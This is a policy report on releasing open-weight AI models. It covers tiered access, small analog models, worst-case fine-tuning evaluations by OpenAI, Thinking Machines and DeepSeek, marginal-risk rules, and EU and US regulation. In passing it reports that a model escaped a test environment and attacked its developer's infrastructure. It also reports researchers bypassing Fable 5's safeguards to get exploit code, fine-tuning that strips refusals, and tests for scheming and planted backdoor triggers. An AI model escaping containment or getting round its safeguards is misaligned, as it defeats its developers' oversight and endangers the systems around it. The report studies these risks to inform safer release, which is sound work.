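Because Anthropic hosts both versions, it can tighten the safeguards or move a customer from one version to the other without retraining the model. But the model that everyone uses still has the restricted abilities, so someone who gets past Fable's safeguards could use them without passing any of the checks for Mythos.

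MiniMax cannot rely on safeguards of this kind for M4, because it intends to publish the weights. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that the model was available only through MiniMax's own services when it launched in early December. The company hoped to release the weights within weeks, after completing internal and outside safety evaluations.

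The general version of MiniMax's model will lack some of the model's abilities. MiniMax will supply these separately to a limited number of compliant research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. The missing abilities are those useful for cyberattacks, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), from a cryptocurrency news site.

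MiniMax had reason for caution because, in its own tests, M4 found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Ma, M4 also combined flaws to escape a test environment and attack the company's infrastructure, which led MiniMax to strengthen its defences.

The protection this split provides depends on whether MiniMax removed the abilities or only trained the model to refuse. Moonshot took a similar step with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the resulting model still matched Mythos 5. If the approved institutions receive the fuller version of M4 as a download, a single leak would make the restriction on the public version pointless.

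MiniMax has released even less of another model, MIM, which found practical attacks on several experimental encryption schemes. CoinLab reports that the company has not published the weights or offered a hosted service, though qualified researchers can request access by email. MiniMax has published the code for the attacks, so outsiders can check whether they work, but only researchers it approves can test what else the model can do.

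### Small public versions of closed models

A developer could keep its frontier model closed and publish a much smaller, similar model for research. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want governments to require every laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish such an "analog model". The laboratory would train it on the same data with a closely matching design, then refine it by distillation from the large model. It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model. The laboratory would release it one to three months after the large model, under a licence that allows most uses.

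The proposal is cheap. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, estimate that an analog model with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That estimate is probably too low for today's largest models. An analog of a model the size of M4 would need between about 14 billion and 137 billion parameters, so even the smallest would be larger than the one they priced. Still, a cost several times higher would be minor for a company that trains such models.

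The proposal depends on whether lessons from a small model also apply to a large one. The main evidence comes from steering vectors, adjustments that push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. One team planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that almost completely suppressed it. They then translated the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The trigger had worked nearly every time in those models, but the vector reduced that to less than 5% of the time. Another team transferred vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

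These results are encouraging, but the larger models had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, while a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at the largest scale, and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Transfer could also help attackers, because a way to defeat the analog's safeguards may work on the closed model too. Upadhyay and colleagues would therefore require a security evaluation before each release.

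Proponents of analogs, miniature versions of closed models, cite Meta's Llama models as a natural experiment because more than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used versions of Llama for safety research. Those studies show strong demand for open weights. But Llama was not a miniature of a closed Meta model, so its popularity does not show that an analog would reveal the faults of the system it came from.

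### A hospital, a security firm and a university

Suppose a developer has a frontier model that is unusually good at hacking and biology, and three organisations want to use it.

A hospital might want to summarize patient records that it isn't allowed to send to an outside company. Mishcon de Reya lists this kind of restriction and the need for an audit trail among the main reasons for running weights locally. The hospital doesn't need a model that can attack networks or design viruses, so a download with those abilities removed would suit it if it could afford the hardware. A much smaller open-weight model might work just as well.

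Unlike the hospital, a security firm needs a model that will write attacks, because it tests clients' systems with their permission. It doesn't need the weights if it can get hosted access to a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic offers with Mythos. The provider could ask for proof that each client had agreed to the test. But the firm would have to let the provider see its clients' unrepaired flaws, and it would risk losing the service mid-contract. In July 2026 Mishcon de Reya considered local open weights the only reliable way to do such work.

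A university laboratory wants to find out why the model's refusals fail. Sending requests to the model would not be enough, because the researchers have to examine and change its internal activity. Supervised inspection would let them do so on the full model, but other laboratories could repeat the experiment only if the provider admitted them too and kept the old model available. With an analog model, they would not depend on the provider, but it might not have the fault they want to study.

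Publishing the full weights would meet all three needs, but it would also give the dangerous abilities to everyone else. Offering only hosted access would meet the security firm's needs but not the hospital's. If the developer instead made a separate arrangement for each organisation, only the reduced version would leave its control.

### Who passes the vetting?

The most common objection to these arrangements is that vetting favours established institutions. A large company has lawyers, a security department and a track record to show a provider, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have none of these. Access can also depend on location, as with MiniMax, which reserves the fuller version of M4 for institutions in China.

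Providers also have a conflict of interest when they choose who gets access. They could turn away a potential competitor, or a researcher known for publishing unflattering results, and call it a safety decision. Mishcon de Reya favours tiered access over both unrestricted local models and a closed service whose abilities the provider can reduce without notice, but only if it comes with real accountability.

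A provider could answer much of the objection by publishing its criteria, deciding within a fixed time and giving written reasons for refusals. Applicants could appeal to someone outside the company. An independent body could check each applicant once on behalf of several providers, so that small organisations wouldn't have to repeat the process. A university or software foundation could vouch for individuals. Permission to use a model is still worth little to someone who cannot pay for the computing. Thinking Machines has announced grants for safety researchers, but one company's grants won't reach most of those who need help.

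Easier vetting would let in more people who lie about their purposes, which matters more for downloads than for hosted access. Because a provider can close a hosted account it approved by mistake, it can accept applicants with weak credentials, give them low limits at first and raise these as it learns how they behave. It cannot take back weights that someone has downloaded. Small institutions would therefore have the best chance of fair treatment under hosted access, and would remain at a disadvantage if their work requires a copy of the weights.

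## What must be shown before weights are released?

Because nobody can take back published weights, a developer has to find out beforehand what people could do with the model, including people who alter it. Some laws require developers to test their models, but OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek each designed their own procedure for deciding whether to publish. Combined, their procedures have five steps:

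1. **Choose the dangers.** The developer decides which harmful abilities to look for, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and how much ability would be too much.
2. **Test the model as shipped.** Evaluators measure what the model does with its refusals in place.
3. **Test it after worst-case fine-tuning.** Evaluators train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, to see what others could do once its weights are public.
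4. **Compare it with what people already have.** The difference is the marginal risk of the release.
5. **Decide.** The developer can publish the weights, publish a version without some abilities, keep the model on its own servers, or wait.

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm mainly by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined person could do, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats tests of deliberately altered models as necessary for judging the risks of a release.

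### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The first large use of worst-case fine-tuning came in August 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

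Wallace and colleagues tested whether the altered model would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls "High" in biology or hacking. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The policy also covers self-improvement, but they did not test it because the model was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

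They began by training the model not to refuse, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tried out answers and was rewarded for those that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a test of graduate-level science.

For biology, they also trained the model on specialised material and to search the web while it reasoned. Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures was its weakest skill compared with human experts, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into published procedures to create training exercises.

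The results varied widely between tests. One set of written questions covered five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release. The shipped model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts, so the shipped model's score was no guide to this ability. But on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the model stayed below the expert standard of 54% even after fine-tuning.

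Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High in biology. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model with web access.

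The model's hacking ability hardly changed after the researchers trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained the solutions. The model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

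Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, more than because it lacked security knowledge. An attacker could compensate by trying repeatedly, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching for flaws in public code on their own computer, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

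OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the weights. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach that level even after such fine-tuning. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

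One exception was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, which used procedures that biologists had written down from their own work. Both the released and the fine-tuned model clearly beat the other open-weight models on it. Wallace and colleagues therefore describe the added risk as small, and accept that the release may have contributed some new ability in biology.

OpenAI's study is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, but it does not establish an upper limit on what attackers could do. The training data were limited and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were simple, and an attacker might get better results from a system that divides work among several models. An attacker could also teach the model some of the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. And since released weights cannot be recalled, people can apply methods invented after August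 2025. A developer that releases weights therefore needs a margin between the worst result in its tests and the level it considers unacceptable.

The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven, though it erred on the side of caution. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model to be dangerous but tested its rivals' models without doing the same. This probably made the rivals look weaker than they could become, and so exaggerated how much gpt-oss-120b added.

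Few university groups could spend millions of dollars attacking their own model, so requiring such tests of everyone would stop many harmless releases. The expense is easier to justify for a model near the frontier, where it is a small part of the training budget and the possible harm is greater.

### Inkling and the outside testers

In July 2026, Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, and added outside testers. Its internal tests covered weapons and hacking, ordinary requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts that combined text, images and sound in 17 languages. For weapons and hacking, evaluators checked what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings.

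Four organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users such as children and people at risk of suicide, and FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage its work or behave differently when it recognised a test. For each area, they reported either that Inkling had no abilities that would meaningfully add to the danger already posed by existing open-weight models, or that its safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

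Outside testers are a useful check because a developer has an interest in finding its own model harmless. But matching the safeguards of other open-weight models is an easy standard, since many of those models refuse few requests.

The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The altered versions were still comparable to existing open-weight models. As Thinking Machines describes it, this experiment was narrower than OpenAI's because it removed the refusals without training the models to be better at biology or hacking. It provides good evidence of what an ordinary user could do with a cheap, altered copy, but weaker evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

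Thinking Machines asked for more than OpenAI in one respect. It considered it important that a model add no new dangerous ability, but not sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. Suppose two models get the same score on a hacking test, but one needs a rack of specialised chips and the other runs on a laptop. Comparing their scores would show no marginal risk in publishing the second, even though many more people could then use the ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scores left out such differences, including how easily people can fine-tune a model and how often it makes things up.

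### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 makes such a procedure a standing rule and requires separate approval for publishing weights. The company compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models on each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.

| Level | The model's ability in one area of danger | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
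|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without the provider's filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

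A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company's policy assigns a level to each danger separately. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore still be L3 in hacking. At L2, DeepSeek must favour safeguards that keep working after release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

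The tests cover what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in each form of release reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to show how capability differs from inclination. A model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. For open weights, a harmless inclination is only limited reassurance, because fine-tuning can change it.

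Before it publishes any model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is more realistic than testing the hosted version, but it is not worst-case fine-tuning. Published accounts of the policy describe switching off the filters, which leaves the model's trained refusals intact. If DeepSeek stopped there, it would miss abilities like the one OpenAI uncovered when its model went from refusing every question about biological threats to beating the experts.

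The policy also contains no numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. It promises to summarise the test results and its reasons in the document that accompanies each model. Outsiders will therefore learn that a model passed, but may not learn how close it came to a red line.

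The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law, policy and product, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them. These arrangements make it harder for one team to push a release through, but company employees still make the final decision. 刘 writes that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly keep the safety commitments they set themselves, especially where safety conflicts with commercial interests.

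### Why measure marginal risk at all?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University paper, proposed a framework for measuring marginal risk. An analyst names a specific threat, considers existing defences against it, estimates how much risk the open model adds, and states how uncertain the estimate is. The paper applied the framework to seven kinds of misuse, from biological weapons to voice cloning, and found that existing studies rarely assessed marginal risk rigorously.

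Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of a set of questions about a dangerous toxin, and people using an ordinary search engine correctly answer 28%. The model adds only two percentage points, so a developer who withheld it would protect the public from very little and deprive researchers and businesses of the whole model. Without the comparison to a search engine, almost any capable model would look dangerous, since textbooks contain dangerous facts too.

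The result depends on what the evaluator counts as already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would count closed models as well as open ones, on the grounds that copying an ability that is already cheap and accessible adds little risk. But a provider can filter a closed model and suspend customers who misuse it. If evaluators treat a closed model's full abilities as available to everyone, they will underestimate what a criminal gains from an equally capable open-weight model.

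OpenAI and DeepSeek draw different conclusions from comparing their models with closed ones. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking a hosted model. They found it reassuring that gpt-oss-120b mostly scored lower, partly because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. Under DeepSeek's policy, matching the leading closed models is a reason for more caution. DeepSeek's approach is safer when the closed models are dangerous, because releasing the weights of an equally capable model would give its abilities to people no provider could monitor.

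### How small steps add up

Even with a perfect comparison, a rule about marginal risk limits only how much risk each release adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases can still add up to a substantial one. If each release may add at most *m* units of risk, *n* releases may add as much as *n* × *m*, and the rule does not limit *n*.

Suppose evaluators score models from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous ability after worst-case fine-tuning. In January the strongest open-weight model scores 40. A developer may publish a new model if it scores no more than five points above the strongest open-weight model already available. Five companies then publish in turn. The last two columns show the decisions that other rules would have produced for the same models.

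| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Marginal limit of 5 points | Fixed ceiling of 60 | At most 10 points above January's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 4 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| B | 48 | 4 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| C | 53 | 5 | Allow | Allow | Stop |
| D | 57 | 4 | Allow | Allow | Stop |
| E | 62 | 5 | Allow | Stop | Stop |

Under the marginal rule, every company can truthfully report that its model added no more than five points, even though together the models raised the danger by 22 points. If a beginner could carry out a serious attack once the score reached 60, the models would have reached that threshold without any single developer causing a large increase.

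Suppose a sixth company publishes a model without testing it, and the model scores 75. A careful developer may then publish a model that scores 80. The least careful developer has set the standard for everyone else, and it won't come down because nobody can recall the weights.

Supporters of the marginal rule reasonably reply that once a model that scores 75 is available, withholding one that scores 74 prevents little harm and hurts legitimate users. This is often correct for a single decision, but the rule gives developers poor incentives. A company that expects a rival to release a dangerous model has less reason to spend money on removing dangerous abilities from its own, since it can wait until the rival's release makes its own model acceptable.

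Wallace and colleagues saw from their own results that a series of releases could gradually reach High levels without any obvious jump, so they recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The baseline for marginal risk can rise quickly. In OpenAI's tests of August 2025, none of the models could complete even the easy simulated networks without hints. By November 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro could sometimes take over a small corporate network in AISI's tests. The networks were different, and AISI's results do not show that each developer in between applied a marginal test, but a company that compares its model with Kimi today starts from a much higher level.

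DeepSeek's policy only partly avoids the problem. L1 depends entirely on the strongest open-weight model, so in the invented sequence the same model, scoring 74, would be L2 before the careless release and L1 afterwards, when it would escape the red-line analysis. The boundary between L2 and L3 also rises as closed models improve. However, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to danger as well as its marginal one. That would help if a high cumulative figure could stop a release.

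### Uncertain scores

Imprecise tests make the small-steps problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several percentage points on some of their tests, and the hacking tests are especially noisy. If a new model scores four points higher than the strongest open-weight model, with a margin of error of five points on that difference, its true score could be anywhere from one point lower to nine points higher than the older model's.

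A developer could accurately report that it had found no statistically significant increase. But small, noisy tests make that result more likely, so a standard based on it rewards developers for testing badly. A stricter rule would require the top of the range to fall within the limit. The model in this example would fail a five-point limit because the true increase could be nine points, which would give the developer a reason to pay for a larger test. The stricter rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to rule out a large increase instead of having the release presumed safe until someone detects a difference.

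### Possible repairs

The most direct fix is an absolute ceiling. OpenAI's High level is one, since a model that reached it would count as dangerous even if a rival had already released a similar model. Such a ceiling is hard to set because "meaningful help to beginners" describes real-world harm, while the tests mostly use harmless substitutes for steps that might hold an attacker back. Somebody has to judge which scores on the substitutes correspond to real danger. A ceiling set too low would keep useful models from the public, while one set too high would take effect only after dangerous models had been released.

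A fixed reference date avoids that judgement. Regulators would compare every model with what was available on, say, 1 January, and limit the total increase during the year. A careless release in March would not loosen the rule for anyone else in April. But the comparison would become less realistic over time, and by December the rule might block a model that added nothing to what people could already download. Updating the reference each January would reduce this problem but allow another series of small increases from a higher base.

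Regulators could also leave untested models out of the comparison, so that nobody could benefit from a rival's carelessness. Like the other two repairs, this would sometimes block a careful developer from releasing a model whose abilities were already available from someone else. That is tolerable if the rule also binds the careless developer. Otherwise, users will move to the careless developer's models, and the public will get little extra safety. A company that voluntarily adopts a ceiling faces the same problem if its competitors have none.

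A combination seems better than any single test. A developer could use marginal risk to avoid pointless restrictions on models below a ceiling, but would need a much stronger case to release anything above it, whatever rivals had done. The ceiling would have to apply to every model, including those that a comparison with rivals would put in the lowest category.

Test results can go out of date because developers keep changing their models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that developers repeat the affected tests whenever they make a material change to the training data or methods, the model's design, its ability to use tools or work as an agent, or the form of release. It uses DeepSeek-R1 to show why old results may mislead. If people can still trick a model into giving harmful help, better reasoning makes that help more useful, and fine-tuning can weaken the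 safeguards further. Developers have to run the new tests before each new release, because tests run after publication can only inform defenders.

### How many developers do this?

Very few developers evaluate open-weight models in a way that suits the models' particular risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, which developers mostly designed for closed models, do not account for risks distinctive to open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" to fill the gap. Only one of the 37 families met all four of the criteria numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

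That count treats every family equally, so it does not show what share of the most capable models lacked suitable tests. It also ended before Thinking Machines released Inkling and before DeepSeek published its policy, so practice among leading developers may have improved. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's study was an exception. Governments have not filled this gap in testing everywhere. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the American voluntary review of frontier models apparently excludes open-weight ones.

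The lack of testing also makes it harder for developers to measure marginal risk properly, even when they want to. To measure the risk a new model adds, a company needs to know the worst that existing models can do, and Wallace and colleagues lacked the resources to fine-tune every rival model for comparison. A public testing body could fine-tune and test the strongest open-weight models once and share the scores with everyone. AISI's hacking comparisons are a start, but developers have nothing similar in biology to support a claim that a release adds little risk.

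## How do European and American rules in force treat open models?

Neither the European Union nor the United States forbids developers from publishing a model's weights. The EU's AI Act exempts most open models from some paperwork, but not the most powerful ones, whose developers must test them and reduce their risks. California requires anyone who trains a sufficiently large model to report on its safety, whether or not the weights become public. The US federal government reviews advanced models before release under a voluntary, unpublished framework that reportedly covers only closed models.

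### Two layers of duties in Europe

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and made it available in Europe. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as making a model available. The European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

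Article 53 gives every such provider four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for the regulator.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Their providers outside the EU are also exempt from Article 54's requirement to appoint a legal representative there. The exemption makes sense because anyone can examine published weights and a published description of the model's design. The other two duties remain because the weights don't show what a developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright.

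The second layer covers models with systemic risk, such as large-scale harm to public safety or loss of human control. Under Article 51, a model falls into this layer if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other evidence, such as test results or the number of businesses using it. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception.

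The law firm Freshfields explains that the open-source exemption ends at this point, so the paperwork duties apply again. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

The exemption saves developers of smaller models from having to prepare two sets of documents. This matters to a university or a volunteer project, but is unlikely to determine whether a large company publishes its weights. Under the Act, a company that publishes one of the largest models has the same duties as one that keeps such a model on its own servers, and will find some of them harder to meet.

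### Which licences qualify

In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that explain which models count as free and open-source. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the main conditions: the licence must be free and open-source, the provider must not make money from the model, and the model's weights, architecture and information about its use must be public. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission's AI Office bases its enforcement on them.

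A qualifying licence lets people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with very large numbers of users to get special permission. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because a company with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask Meta for a separate licence. A developer may still ask for credit, or require people who share a modified version to use the same terms.

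The guidelines also accept narrow, proportionate terms that forbid uses posing a serious risk to public safety or fundamental rights. This is more permissive than the Open Source Initiative's definition, and it lets a developer ban weapons work and still keep the exemption.

A provider loses the exemption if it gives a model to academics for free but charges businesses, or if customers can obtain the model only by buying support. But it may sell optional services alongside a model that is otherwise free, so a company can publish weights and charge for hosting the same model, as many open-weight developers do.

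### Who answers for a modified model

Thousands of people fine-tune each popular open-weight model, and treating all of them as providers would burden hobbyists with paperwork. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will exceed it only in exceptional circumstances, and even then their duties are limited to the modification.

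Outsiders often don't know how much computation a developer used. In that case, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

This rule protects small developers well, but it measures how much computation a modification uses rather than what the modification does. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so someone who publishes a version without safeguards stays far below the threshold and has no duties as a provider. Other laws may still apply to that person, especially if someone uses the model to commit a crime. The AI Act instead makes the original developer consider, before release, what other people could do with the weights.

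Responsibility can also shift when a developer excludes use of its model in the EU. Suppose an American company publishes weights, and a Korean company builds them into software that it sells in France. The American company is normally the model's provider, but Freshfields explains that if the American company has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Korean company takes on the provider's duties. This keeps someone responsible for a model that reaches European customers, but it may require a small software company to produce documentation that only the developer could write.

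### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Article 55 states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines. Independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the Commission that a different method is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

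That chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories must examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers almost the same list. A signatory defines in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that standard, and sends the AI Office a report explaining why it decided to release the model.

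Under the Code, a developer that publishes weights cannot easily rely on trained refusals, because safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The Code suggests staged access as one possible safeguard but does not require it. A developer may publish immediately if it can justify its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Signatories must also protect weights from theft until they publish or delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that people can already download. One careless release therefore lowers the standard for everyone else, as it would under a marginal-risk test.

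The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that hosts its model could comply within hours, but one that has published the weights could not take them back. The Commission therefore has the most influence over an open-weight model between notification and release. A developer usually knows the size of a training run in advance and may have to notify the Commission before it finishes, which leaves the Commission some time to ask questions.

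The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, including the exemption for open models and the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties depend on what an AI system does, so an employer who ranks job applicants with a downloaded model will have the same duties as one who pays for a hosted model.

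The Omnibus also gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set up the regulatory sandboxes that the Act requires. It banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Unlike a compute threshold, a rule about use can cover the small open models that people use to make such images, but the authorities have to find whoever breaks the rule.

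### The federal review in the United States

American federal policy has favoured open models under two presidents. In July 2024 the Biden administration's NTIA reported that it saw no need for restrictions at that time (Fortune, 2024). The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended encouraging open-source and open-weight AI.

Policy on the most capable models changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how good its Mythos model was at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a secret test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no compute threshold.

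It also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose the partners who get early access. The law firm Pillsbury notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed up to 90 days of government access.

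This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The order relies on existing criminal law for harm that has already happened, and tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Even if open models are never reviewed, the clearinghouse could help defenders find and fix flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

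The exclusion of open models comes from the framework, which officials showed to selected companies on 4 August, and not from the order itself. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. The framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

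According to the same report, the government keeps a model under review in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it, and the developer limits its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, since results from an early version might not apply to the final one.

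Almost everything the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the August meetings. Attendees included staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that the test might need to be secret but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

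### Has voluntary review become licensing?

The government's treatment of Claude Fable 5 is the main evidence that the review is less voluntary than it looks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

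On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. It also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, provided it used a transparent process set out in law.

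The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It also quotes an unnamed White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Anthropic had resisted when officials asked it to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

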